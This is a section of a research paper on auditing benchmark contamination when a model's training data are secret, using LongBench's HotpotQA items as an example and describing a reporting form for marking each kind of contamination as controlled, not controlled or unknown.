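### When the training data are secret

The first four steps need only public files, so they work for any model. The search for exposed items fails because an outsider can search C4 but cannot know whether a commercial model trained on C4, a filtered version of it, or something else. If a HotpotQA question and its answer appear in several public web corpora, the model's developer probably collected them too, but even if they don't appear, the developer may have collected them from a code repository or a licensed collection.

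Ancestry tracing also fails because there is no documentation to trace. The auditor can still run the closed-book test, which requires only access to the model, but its result remains ambiguous without the search. The auditor can also report separate scores for each source dataset, but cannot separate exposed items from unexposed ones.

Angulo and colleagues propose a form for reporting what is and is not known in such cases. Whoever publishes a score attaches the form and marks each kind of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. If they mark "unknown", they must say whether nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. This lets readers see whether an evaluator was unable to find out or did not try.

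An outside evaluator reporting a commercial model's score on LongBench's HotpotQA items would have to mark the model's exposure to those items as unknown and unverifiable. Exposure to the source texts would be "not controlled", because the passages come from Wikipedia, and Bai and colleagues did nothing to make them unfamiliar. Exposure to the style of question would be "unknown, not checked" unless the evaluator had also tested the model on altered versions of the items.

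Current reports rarely contain this much. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one evaluation in each of 38 documents, including developers' model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and an author resolved the coders' disagreements. They found that 5% of the documents fully described controls against exposure to the test items, and another 16% mentioned the subject. None fully described controls against exposure to the source texts. These rates are only a rough guide to the field because the sample is small and 21 of the 41 documents originally selected came from seven organisations.

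Outsiders can't verify what a developer writes in the form, which is also a weakness of lineage graphs. A developer could make its entries easier to check without releasing any training data by running the search itself and publishing the matching rule, the search date and the identifiers of the exposed items. Outsiders could then calculate separate scores for HotpotQA's exposed and unexposed questions, and compare the list with what they find in public corpora. If a question appeared with its answer in every public corpus but not on the developer's list, they would have reason to ask how the developer searched.
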